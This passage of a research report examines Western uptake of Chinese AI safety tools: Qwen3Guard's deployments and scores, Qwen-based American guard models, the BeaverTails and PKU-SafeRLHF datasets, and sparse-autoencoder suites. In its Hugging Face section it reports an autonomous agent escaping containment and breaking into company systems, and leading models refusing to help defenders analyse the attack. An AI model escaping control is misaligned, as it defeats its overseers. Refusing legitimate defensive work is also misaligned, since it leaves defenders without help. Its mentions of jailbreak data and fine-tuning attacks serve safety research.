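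The streaming variant, which checks an answer while a chatbot is writing it, is harder to adopt for reasons unrelated to its accuracy or politics. According to Mozilla.ai's page *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, users must allow their computers to run code that comes with the model. They also need a version of Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library, older than version 5. A company's security staff may object to running outside code, and its engineers may not want to keep an old version of the library for one filter.

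vLLM, an open program that many companies use to run language models on their own hardware, has published instructions for Qwen3Guard too. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* gives the commands for starting the model on a single graphics processor, from either NVIDIA or AMD, and for sending it a test prompt. An engineer who already uses vLLM could have the guard model running in minutes. The instructions contain no information about who has done so.

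### OVHcloud's hosted service

The evidence from OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, is stronger because the company runs Qwen3Guard itself. In OVHcloud's *Safety first*, an employee explains how customers can send text to the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter versions on its servers and receive a label. The service was free during a trial period. OVHcloud's staff had tested guard models and found Qwen3Guard "the most effective in safeguarding content".

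This is deployment in a limited sense. OVHcloud, a Western company, offers the Chinese guard model Qwen3Guard as part of a commercial platform. It does not say how many users the model has, name any customers, or state that it uses the model to filter any chatbot of its own. A hosting company can add a model to its catalogue at little cost and remove it if nobody wants it.

OVHcloud reports that both versions missed 20% of harmful texts. It calls this figure the "attack success rate", although it measures failures of the filter, not of a chatbot. The larger version wrongly flagged 4% of harmless texts and the smaller one 6%.

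Mozilla.ai's measurements of false alarms are much less favourable. The page *Qwen3Guard* lists two of its false-alarm rates, and a third can be calculated from the F1 score of 0.760456 on JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. F1 equals 2*T* ÷ (2*T* + *E*), where *T* is the number of harmful requests the model caught and *E* is its total number of errors. The only whole numbers that fit are *T* = 100 and *E* = 63, since 200 ÷ 263 = 0.760456. Qwen3Guard must therefore have caught every harmful request and wrongly flagged 63 of the harmless ones.

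| Tester | Harmless texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud, 8B version | Its own test | 4% |
| OVHcloud, 0.6B version | Its own test | 6% |
| Mozilla.ai | XSTest | 13% |
| Mozilla.ai | JailbreakBench | 63% |
| Mozilla.ai | OR-Bench | 81% |

The choice of texts probably explains most of the spread. OR-Bench consists largely of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which ordinary customers seldom write. The library's default strict mode, which flags more text, may also have raised Mozilla.ai's rates. OVHcloud does not describe its test data, so a company in a field such as medicine or security, where harmless questions often sound alarming, should not rely on the 4% figure.

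### Safety training at NVIDIA and Reflection

An American developer could use a Chinese guard model out of public view, to filter the data on which it trains a chatbot. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a step where this could have happened. The company built its safety training data as follows:

1. It collected prompts about harmful content, jailbreaks, bias and copyright, along with prompts meant to provoke needless refusals.
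2. Small classifiers looked for features such as a risk of self-harm or hidden malicious instructions.
3. These features determined how the chatbot should respond, for example by refusing, offering a helpline or answering only the harmless part.
4. A model wrote a short line of reasoning and then an answer that followed from it.
5. A "content-moderation classifier" removed any answers it flagged as unsafe.

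NVIDIA does not identify the classifier in the last step. It could be Qwen3Guard, but it is more likely to be one of NVIDIA's own guard models, several of which could do the job. NVIDIA is probably not trying to hide a Chinese supplier, because elsewhere in *Nemotron 3 Super* it openly credits DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, MiniMax-M2.5 and several Qwen models with producing training data on subjects such as mathematics and programming.

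Reflection, an American start-up, describes its judges more fully in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a downloadable model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection created safety training examples by giving a model its safety policy and having it write several answers to each request. An LLM judge discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer quoted the policy, and Reflection trained on the resulting examples without including the policy.

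In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a judge classified each of Beam's responses as an answer, a refusal or a "pivot", which steered the conversation towards something safe. Beam earned a reward for answering harmless requests and for refusing or pivoting on harmful ones. For jailbreaks, the judge also received the plain request behind the disguise. For tasks in which Beam acted as an agent, the judge received the earlier conversation and the unsafe action to watch for.

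Reflection does not name either judge. Qwen3Guard would have been a poor fit because, although it can recognise refusals, it applies Alibaba's categories instead of Reflection's policy and has no separate label for pivoting. A general-purpose model with written instructions would suit the task better.

Reflection did get outside help with safety, training on jailbreaks from Gray Swan, an American security company, and commissioning tests from Gray Swan and another firm, Irregular. Chinese developers appear in the *Beam Model Technical Report* mainly as competitors. Reflection compared Beam's knowledge of biological weapons with that of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and other Chinese models.

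### American guard models that use Qwen

Chinese general-purpose models have had a larger role in American safety work than Chinese guard models have. A guard model that an American team builds on Qwen counts as an American tool, not as uptake of Chinese safety work.

A guard model built on Alibaba's Qwen may contain little of Alibaba's thinking about safety, as PolyGuard shows. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. They chose the larger Qwen model and the Mistral model for their strong results in many languages. Of the 1.91 million training samples, about 1.47 million were translations of WildGuard's American dataset, and the rest were real conversations between people and chatbots.

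PolyGuard's labels came almost entirely from American sources. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o each assigned categories of harm to the WildGuard samples. When their labels differed, the team consulted WildGuard's original labels and a large Llama model. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly in other languages. PolyGuard also uses the same list of harms as Llama Guard 3.

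The team's results suggest that it could have managed without Qwen. These are F1 scores on PolyGuard's own test set:

| Version | Harmful prompts | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 87.1 | 74.1 | 83.6 |
| Mistral, 8B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 83.8 | 66.8 | 81.4 |

Replacing the larger Qwen model with the Mistral one changes each score by about one point or less. Only Alibaba can run the same comparison on its political prompts, which could settle whether the Qwen base explains PolyGuard's relatively high score on them. If the Mistral version did equally well, the base could not be the reason.

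*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) is a second American project built on Qwen. Researchers from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One fine-tuned Qwen3 and other models to read a company's written rules and check a conversation against them. An ordinary guard model does not know these rules. The paper gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund that its chatbot had offered by mistake. No standard list of harms includes offering refunds.

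DynaGuard's developers generated 40,000 sets of rules, with conversations that followed or broke them. GPT-4o checked each conversation against one rule at a time, which is easier than checking all of them together. The developers then trained DynaGuard to apply the whole set at once. On the project's test of 543 handmade examples, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of only 13.1. Qwen again supplied language ability, while American models supplied most of the judgements. Capital One's participation does not show that the bank uses DynaGuard with its customers.

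NVIDIA used Qwen3-32B to produce training data for Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, a guard model fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3 that appeared on Hugging Face in November 2025. NVIDIA had Qwen explain why the existing labels in two of its own datasets were correct, shortened each explanation to one sentence, and trained the guard model on the results. Automatic filters and human reviewers checked the explanations for political bias and propaganda. NVIDIA evidently thought that a Chinese model might bring unwanted political views into an American safety tool, but considered the risk manageable.

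Qwen had a larger part in the successor. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (NVIDIA, 2026) lists a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters among those that wrote prompts and answers to go with images. The same model was one of three that labelled some of the synthetic data, alongside models from Google and Mistral. Two newer Qwen models supplied the reasoning. Human annotators labelled other data, and the list of harms was NVIDIA's own, but some of the verdicts the guard model learned from may have come from Alibaba's Qwen.

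| American guard model | Base | What Qwen contributed | Main source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | Qwen2.5 or Mistral | The base of two versions | Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and WildGuard's labels |
| DynaGuard | Qwen3 and others | A base | GPT-4o for its own dataset |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Gemma 3 | Explanations of labels | NVIDIA's existing datasets |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Gemma 3 | Text, some labels and reasoning | People, with Qwen, Google and Mistral models |

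These developers, like their Chinese counterparts, seem willing to use the other country's models and data as long as they can decide for themselves what counts as unsafe.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In July 2026, Hugging Face used a general Chinese model rather than a safety tool to investigate a security incident. An autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology had escaped containment and broken into the company's systems. Leading American models declined to analyse data from the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from Zhipu AI in Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

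Hugging Face, an American company, therefore used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, for urgent work on AI security. But GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model rather than an open safety tool, and Hugging Face needed it to read and explain dangerous material, whereas a guard model flags such material for blocking.

The case still weakens one possible explanation for the lack of Chinese guard models in American products, which is that Chinese origin alone rules a model out for sensitive uses. Hugging Face, a prominent American company, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems. However, it did so in an emergency, after American models had refused. A company choosing a permanent filter has more time and more American options. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models under a programme for trusted users, so Hugging Face may not need GLM-5.2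 next time.

### Reasons to adopt Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard's permissive Apache 2.0 licence is an advantage over Llama Guard, which comes with Meta's own licence, and NVIDIA's Gemma-based guard models, which carry Google's terms and its list of prohibited uses. Companies can also download Qwen3Guard's weights and run it on their own computers without sending customers' messages to Alibaba. Hoover and colleagues note that this kind of control matters to hospitals and banks.

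Alibaba advertises support for 119 languages in Qwen3Guard, compared with 17 for PolyGuard and 12 for the guard model that NVIDIA released in June 2026. The actual advantage may be smaller, because Alibaba translated its training samples into only 15 languages besides Chinese and English. In most of the others, Qwen3Guard probably relies on the existing language abilities of its base model, Qwen3.

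The model's accuracy for its size may be the best reason to use it. The table shows F1 scores for both languages of TRACE, Wu and colleagues' test, which may favour Chinese guard models.

| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | 8 billion | 86.0 | 80.8 |
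| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5 | 62.9 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard roughly matches NVIDIA's guard model with less than a tenth of the parameters. A smaller model is usually cheaper and faster, which matters to a company that has to check every message. But PolyGuard has the highest scores in the table, so a buyer who cares most about accuracy could choose an American tool.

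*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, another large test, had a similar result. It compared 14 guard models on 79,331 samples, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, at 84%. Recall is a more forgiving measure because it doesn't count false alarms, which were the model's main weakness in Mozilla.ai's tests.

The choice of mode can turn this advantage into a disadvantage. In Zhu and colleagues' averages over several sets of text prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 84.2 in loose mode but 76.8 in strict mode, compared with 77.1 for WildGuard and 80.0 for NVIDIA's reasoning guard. On answers, strict mode did better, scoring 78.8 against 76.3 for loose mode. A programmer who keeps Mozilla.ai's default of strict mode may therefore get results on prompts no better than those of an older American model.

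### Reasons to avoid it

Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics is an obvious worry for a Western company. Its definition covers only deliberate falsehoods, but Alibaba has not published the test that would show how the model applies it. OVHcloud warns customers that a Chinese company's idea of toxic content may differ from theirs and suggests ignoring categories they do not need.

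Companies that ignore Qwen3Guard's "politically sensitive" category can miss other harmful content because, as OVHcloud points out, the model returns only one category for each text, even if several apply. If a message spreads a false story about a politician and urges readers to attack him, Qwen3Guard might label it "politically sensitive", and these companies would let the threat through.

The list NVIDIA uses also has a category for politics, misinformation and conspiracy theories, so a political category is not unique to China. It matters more how often each model flags accurate or merely critical statements. Artificial Analysis, Mozilla.ai and OVHcloud publish no separate results for political text, so a cautious buyer would have to run its own test.

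Qwen3Guard's fixed list of categories may put off Western customers more than any single category on it. Operators can ignore categories but cannot add them, while DynaGuard, NVIDIA's newer guard models, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard all accept written rules. The difference affects how researchers test the models. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which examines whether guard models take account of what a user is authorised to do, gave Granite Guardian custom criteria but had to use Qwen3Guard's standard categories, treating both "unsafe" and "controversial" as decisions to block. The newer Chinese model YuFeng-XGuard accepts custom rules, but Artificial Analysis did not include it.

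Purchasing rules could matter more than test scores, because a supplier whose customers refuse software from Chinese companies cannot use Qwen3Guard. The wording of such a rule would determine which American tools it also excludes. A ban on Chinese model weights would cover the Qwen versions of PolyGuard but not the Mistral version. It would also not cover NVIDIA's guard models, because NVIDIA trained them on text from Qwen but built them on Google's Gemma. A ban on any contribution from a Chinese model would exclude NVIDIA's models as well.

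The largest American developers have the least need for a Chinese guard model. Meta, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI all publish their own guard models, which they can adjust to their own policies. The more likely adopters are smaller companies that want a cheap multilingual filter and have no safety team to build one.

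## Do Western developers use Chinese safety datasets?

At least one large American company has trained its models on a Chinese safety dataset. Microsoft used data from Peking University's BeaverTails in the safety training of its Phi-3 models. The other documented Western uses are in testing and research, and the dataset's non-commercial licence may explain why companies rarely report training their own models on it. BeaverTails and its successor, PKU-SafeRLHF, also draw on American work. Many of the questions in BeaverTails came from Anthropic, and the answers in both datasets were generated by models built on Meta's Llama.

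### What the datasets contain

Both datasets consist of question-answer pairs. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 333,963 labelled pairs, but this total counts a pair once for each person who labelled it. There are 99,734 distinct pairs, based on 16,851 questions, and an average of 3.34 people labelled each pair.

Annotators judged each question and answer together and marked the pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, terrorism and animal abuse. A pair with a dangerous question therefore counts as safe if the answer removes the danger. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

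In a second stage, annotators ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking doesn't account for law or morality, so accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. BeaverTails has 361,903 comparisons of each kind.

PKU-SafeRLHF has more questions and more detailed labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes 265,000 question-answer pairs based on 44,600 prompts and labelled by 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The dataset also includes 166,800 comparisons between answers. The group's Hugging Face page, PKU-Alignment, offers the prompts, labelled pairs and comparisons as separate downloads.

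The table shows two records from PKU-SafeRLHF. In the first, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. In the second, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database.

| Label | Bribery, answer A | Bribery, answer B | Hacking, answer A | Hacking, answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Suggests an intermediary | Warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer | Longer explanation of phishing | Shorter explanation of phishing |
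| Safety | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harm | Privacy violation, economic crime, white-collar crime | None | National security, cybercrime | National security, cybercrime |
| Severity | Moderate | None | Severe | Severe |
| Ranked more helpful | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranked less harmful | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The separate rankings let developers train a chatbot to be useful within a safety limit. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues trained a reward model, *R*, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, *C*, on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost is meant to be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. They then trained Stanford's chatbot Alpaca-7B to minimise the average value of

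−*R* + λ*C*

where λ is a weight of zero or more. Training raises λ while the average cost is positive, so safety counts for more when the chatbot's answers are too harmful.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the retrained chatbot beat the original about 86% of the time for helpfulness and 83% for harmlessness. A chatbot trained on a single ranking that combined the two qualities won only 65% and 69%, and one trained on Anthropic's preference data won 65% and 66%. These results gave Western developers a reason to try BeaverTails even though Anthropic's data was already available. However, the training methods also differed, so the data may not account for the whole improvement.

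### From Anthropic to Beijing and back

The Peking University team took questions from two sources, Anthropic's red-team data and a Chinese collection called Safety-Prompts. A record that began with Anthropic could have travelled as follows:

1. Someone trying to provoke an Anthropic model typed a harmful question, and Anthropic published the conversation under the permissive MIT licence.
2. Researchers in Beijing took the opening question and added context if it was too short.
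3. They had Alpaca-7B, which Stanford had built on Meta's first Llama model, write several answers.
4. Chinese annotators labelled and ranked the answers.
5. Peking University published the results under CC BY-NC 4.0.
6. Microsoft used data from the collection to train Phi-3.

Microsoft does not list the records it used, so outsiders cannot trace a particular question through the last step. The Peking team also does not say what share of the questions came from Anthropic.

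PKU-SafeRLHF depends on American technology in a different way. Ji and colleagues generated 64% of its prompts with a model they built on Meta's Llama 3 and another 14% with an "uncensored" version of the WizardLM model. Three Alpaca models, built on successive generations of Llama, produced the answers. GPT-4 suggested labels, which human annotators then reviewed. The severity scale also has mostly Western sources, including American film ratings, US emergency management guidance and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

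The main Chinese contribution to both datasets was therefore the judgements behind the labels. The Peking researchers chose the categories of harm, wrote the labelling rules, and hired and supervised the annotators. A Western developer who trains on the labels adopts some of those judgements, but one who uses only the BeaverTails questions may mostly be reusing Anthropic's material.

### Documented Western use

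Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a family of small models whose safety training used preference data from Anthropic and BeaverTails, along with several datasets Microsoft generated itself. The company's red team then looked for remaining weaknesses, and Microsoft created more training data to address them. Phi-3-small, Phi-3-medium and Phi-3.5-MoE went through the same process with the same datasets and slightly more samples.

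This is uptake at the "trained with" level, but BeaverTails' contribution is impossible to measure because the safety training combined all of these sources. Harmful responses fell significantly after that training. Microsoft also modified the outside data using ideas from Safety-Tuned Llamas, a project that trained models on safe responses to instructions. Microsoft may have replaced some of the BeaverTails answers or ignored some of the rankings.

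Two other Microsoft papers, *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) and the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), cite BeaverTails. The first covers the same Phi-3 work. The citation in the second does not by itself show that Microsoft trained Phi-4 on the dataset.

In the United States, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used both datasets from Beijing to test WildGuard. Alibaba then took most of its own test setup from Ai2, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists both datasets in that setup.

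The American red-teaming kit Promptfoo, which Moonshot used to test Kimi K2, has a BeaverTails plugin. According to Promptfoo, the plugin downloads the dataset, removes the safe cases, picks prompts at random from the rest and checks whether the target model handles them appropriately. The plugin is available to every Promptfoo user, but its availability does not show how many use it.

The filter may not work quite as users expect, because BeaverTails labels question-answer pairs rather than questions. One unsafe example in the annotators' instructions pairs a question about whether eating 4,000 milligrams of salt is safe with an answer that says yes. The question is harmless, so a model should pass if it answers correctly and has no need to refuse.

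AIMS, a Stanford research database, now hosts some of the Chinese ratings of Alpaca models. Its *PKU-SafeRLHF* entry lists 39,994 items and three models. Hosting the ratings, like listing them in a catalogue, is not evidence that developers use them.

| Western organisation | What it used | Purpose | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | BeaverTails preference data, with modifications | Safety training for Phi-3 | Trained with |
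| Ai2 | Answers from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF | Measuring WildGuard's accuracy | Tested with |
| Promptfoo | BeaverTails prompts from unsafe pairs | Red-teaming plugin | Tested with, if a user runs it |
| Stanford | PKU-SafeRLHF ratings | Research database | None of the four |

There is less evidence that Western developers use other Chinese datasets. The Carnegie Mellon-led PolyGuard team tested its guard model on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts from Alibaba's research arm. Documented users of S-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, include a group in Saudi Arabia and the developers of a Russian-language guard model, but neither group counts as Western.

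### Unsafe answers as research material

Some researchers value BeaverTails mainly for its harmful answers. Fine-tuning a chatbot on such answers can undo its safety training, and researchers need many of them to study the problem.

*Representation Noising* (2024) presents a defence against this kind of attack. The paper takes unsafe questions with unsafe answers from BeaverTails and matches each with a safe answer, such as a refusal. It uses the resulting 18,106 samples both to protect models and to attack them. Using the same collection for both makes the experiment simpler, but cannot by itself show whether the defence works against different harmful data.

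*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses two Chinese datasets to reduce this problem. The researchers attacked models with unsafe samples from the smaller, 30,000-pair version of BeaverTails and trained the defence's "negative reference models" on harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. The attack and defence data may not be fully separate, since both datasets come from the same group and cover similar harms.

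*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a paper on ways to keep a model safe during ordinary fine-tuning, also uses BeaverTails. The dataset includes a separate set of 700 prompts for safety tests. These three papers are better evidence of what BeaverTails is useful for than of what share of its use is Western.

### The licence

Both datasets have a non-commercial licence, CC BY-NC 4.0. This causes little difficulty for a university, but a company that wants to train a product on the labels needs permission or a legal argument that the restriction does not apply. Microsoft does not explain how it reconciled the licence with its work on Phi-3.

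A company can avoid the restriction by getting the questions from their original source. Oblakov and colleagues excluded non-commercial datasets when they trained their Russian-language guard model, but included Anthropic's red-team data, which they took directly from Anthropic. They used BeaverTails only for testing and PKU-SafeRLHF only to check for overlap with their training data. Western companies could do the same, but they would have to produce their own answers and labels.

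### How reliable are the labels?

The safe and unsafe labels in BeaverTails are much more consistent than the rankings. Annotators agreed on 82% of safety labels, but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, where random choices would agree about half the time. Developers who train on the rankings, as Microsoft apparently did, are therefore using noisy data.

Quality control was strict. A contractor selected about 70 annotators from a pool of roughly 200, and the Peking researchers rejected every batch from the first two weeks. The annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months, largely because the researchers split the labelling into two stages. However, this agreement partly measures how well the annotators learned the researchers' views. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds,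 which may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data.

Disagreement among annotators also limits what a guard model's score can mean. Suppose two annotators each mark 55.4% of pairs as unsafe and disagree on 18.3% of them. They must both mark 46.2% as unsafe, so if one annotator's labels served as the correct answers, the other's F1 score would be

2 × 46.2 ÷ (2 × 46.2 + 18.3) = 0.83

WildGuard scored 84.4 on BeaverTails in Alibaba's tests, and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 86.6 in strict mode. Both models match the labels about as well as annotators match each other, so the two-point gap means little.

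In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 82% of labels. This figure may overstate how often they would agree independently, because the annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions. The annotators were also supposed to rank helpfulness independently of safety, but the bribery record raises doubts about how well they did so. They ranked the refusal as more helpful than the answer that described how to pay a bribe. They may have simply thought the advice was bad, or their disapproval may have influenced the ranking.

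*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's preference data, found a different weakness in BeaverTails. It used an automatic classifier on the harmless part of the dataset and rated 19% of the answers as unhelpful. A developer who trained only on the safety labels could therefore teach a chatbot to be evasive. The audit's figures for BeaverTails need some caution, because it also says that 55% of the dataset's answers are harmless, when about 55% are unsafe.

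### Different ideas of harm

Some labelling rules would surprise an American developer. The BeaverTails instructions put encouraging people to join demonstrations in the same list as violent crime. They also class strong opinions on controversial subjects as unsafe, including opinions about the US president and the Chinese government. But a completely false account of what happened on 6 January 2021 counts as safe, because the annotators considered only errors that affect safety, law or morality.

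PKU-SafeRLHF goes further on politics. Its national security category includes "splitting the country", and its examples of minor harm include privately discussing "reactionary" topics. A medium-sized unauthorised protest counts as moderate harm to public order. To show a model how to add background to harmful questions, the researchers gave it an example about a user who wants to organise political action for Texan independence. Many American developers would regard that as ordinary political speech.

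The definition of harm is broad in other areas too. It includes minor harms, which do not have to be illegal, such as sorting household waste incorrectly and temporary stress at work. A guard model that detects only serious dangers would miss many answers that are unsafe under these rules.

### The spread of scores on SafeRLHF

These differences make one result from Alibaba's tests harder to interpret. Guard models' F1 scores on SafeRLHF ranged from 42.5 to 70.5. The table compares these scores with those on BeaverTails.

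| Guard model | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 | 67.9 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 52.6 | 67.6 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 57.6 | 78.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 64.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 64.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 70.5 | 86.6 |

The spread shows that Llama Guard's verdicts differ from the Peking labels more than WildGuard's do. Poor testing by Alibaba probably doesn't explain this, because Oblakov and colleagues got almost exactly the same results on BeaverTails, measuring 67.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 84.1 for WildGuard.

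Chinese political rules probably explain little of the 28-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. WildGuard did badly on Alibaba's political test, but it matched Qwen3Guard in loose mode on SafeRLHF. Qwen3Guard scores higher than WildGuard there only when it treats "controversial" answers as unsafe, and that setting accounts for 6.3 of the 28 points.

The scores also depend on which SafeRLHF answers the testers choose, so they are hard to interpret without a description of the sample. Ji and colleagues reported F1 scores of 71 for the first Llama Guard and 87 for Llama Guard 2, far above Alibaba's results for the two later versions. The JailbreakEval team tested Llama Guard 3 on a different SafeRLHF sample, where its F1 score was about 67, based on the team's published figures, compared with 45.2 in Alibaba's test.

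A program that flagged everything might do well on Alibaba's SafeRLHF sample, as in its political test. If half of the sample's answers were harmful, the program would get an F1 score of 66.7, higher than any American guard model in the table.

The kind of answers a guard model gets wrong matters more to a Western buyer. In the JailbreakEval sample, Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the harmful answers but flagged almost no harmless ones, as one would expect if it defined harm more narrowly. A developer could test this explanation by using PKU-SafeRLHF's severity labels to remove the minor harms, then scoring the models again. If Llama Guard caught most of the remaining harmful answers, its low score would mainly reflect a difference in policy. If it still missed many severe ones, the buyer would have a good reason to choose another model.

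## Do sparse-autoencoder suites cross the border?

SAE suites cross the border in research, but no American or Chinese company has publicly reported using the other country's suite on its own production models. Researchers at Alibaba and the University of Science and Technology of China have worked with Google's Gemma Scope, and Western projects distribute two Chinese suites, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope. The main barrier is that an SAE fits only the model whose activations it was trained on. Alibaba's engineers can't run Gemma Scope on a Qwen model, so they have trained their own SAEs using American methods.

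### How a TopK autoencoder works

A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* most active features, whereas the basic design penalizes feature activity. OpenAI researchers introduced the TopK design in 2024, and both Chinese suites use it.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, is a convenient example. After each of its 64 layers, the model holds 5,120 activation values for every token. The Qwen team's paper *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives the SAEs for this model a width of "80K", or 16 times the number of activation values, which is 81,920 features. Each SAE processes one token's activations, *x*, as follows:

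1. The encoder computes a score for every feature: *z* = *W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>. The matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> has one row of 5,120 learned weights per feature, so *z* contains 81,920 scores.
2. The selection step computes *f* = TopK(ReLU(*z*)). After ReLU has removed the negative scores, TopK keeps the 50 largest and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activations: *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's "direction", a list of 5,120 numbers. The decoder multiplies the 50 active directions by their scores and adds them up.
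4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, *L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values.

Suppose an SAE has four features and *k* = 2. If the scores are 3, −1, 0.5 and 2, the SAE keeps the two highest, 3 and 2, and rebuilds the activations as *b*<sub>dec</sub> + 3*d*<sub>1</sub> + 2*d*<sub>4</sub>, where *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>4</sub> are the directions of the first and fourth features.

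In Alibaba's sparse autoencoder (SAE), only about one feature in 1,600 is active for any token. Alibaba also released a version that keeps 100 features active per token. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, a page in the documentation of the SAE software library SAELens, lists both versions for all 64 layers and confirms the figure of 81,920 features.

A feature that never reaches the top 50 gets no training signal from the reconstruction loss and stays useless. The Qwen team added a second loss, with a weight of 1/32, to reduce the number of these "dead" features, another idea it took from OpenAI. It also discarded unusually large activations, a technique from an American code library for training SAEs.

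Researchers prefer to download SAEs rather than train their own because the matrices are so large. An SAE for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B has about 839 million weights in its encoder and decoder matrices. A set with one SAE for each of the 64 layers has about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself.

### What Llama Scope took from American work

The Chinese suites were modeled mainly on Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Several earlier SAEs had been trained on proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which made it hard for outsiders to build on the work.

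The Fudan-led team applied the same approach to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B later that year. He and colleagues trained SAEs at four positions in every layer:

- The residual stream, which carries the combined results of all layers so far.
- The output of the attention part, which moves information between tokens.
- The output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.
- A "transcoder", which takes the MLP's input and predicts its output. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features influence one another.

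The team trained two SAEs for each of four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, or 256 in total. One SAE in each pair has about 32,000 features and the other about 128,000, which are 8 and 32 times the model's 4,096 activation values.

The team combined methods from three American companies. It used OpenAI's TopK selection and followed Google DeepMind's plan of covering every layer. It also made three changes to the TopK design, one of them based on an idea from Anthropic, which had trained SAEs on its Claude 3 Sonnet model.

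In OpenAI's SAE design, training repeatedly rescales every feature's direction to a length of one. The Fudan team instead let the lengths vary and ranked each feature by its score multiplied by the length of its direction. They thought the repeated rescaling made training less efficient. Anthropic had used the length in a similar way.

The team also replaced the fixed count of 50 after training. It chose a threshold, θ, so that an average of 50 features exceed it, although the number varies from token to token. A feature therefore no longer drops out just because others are stronger. The resulting rule has the same form as JumpReLU, the activation function in Gemma Scope:

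- *f*<sub>i</sub> = *z*<sub>i</sub> if *z*<sub>i</sub> > θ
- *f*<sub>i</sub> = 0 otherwise

Finally, the team started training with 4,096 active features and reduced the number to 50 over the first tenth of the steps, so that more features could be trained early on.

In tests on three layers, the TopK SAEs needed about 50 active features per token, compared with about 150 for the basic design, and rebuilt the activations at least as well. This Chinese suite for an American model also relied on an American company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to label its features. GPT-4o described a sample of them from the texts that activated them most strongly, and the researchers checked some by hand. About 10% had no recognisable pattern.

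### What Qwen-Scope contains

Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba published in May 2026, covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its 14 "groups" each contain one SAE for every layer of a model, for a total of 544 SAEs. The table compares it with the two older suites. The feature totals for the Chinese suites follow from their published dimensions, and many features probably overlap.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope |
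|---|---|---|---|
| Released by | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Fudan-led team, 2024 | Alibaba, 2026 |
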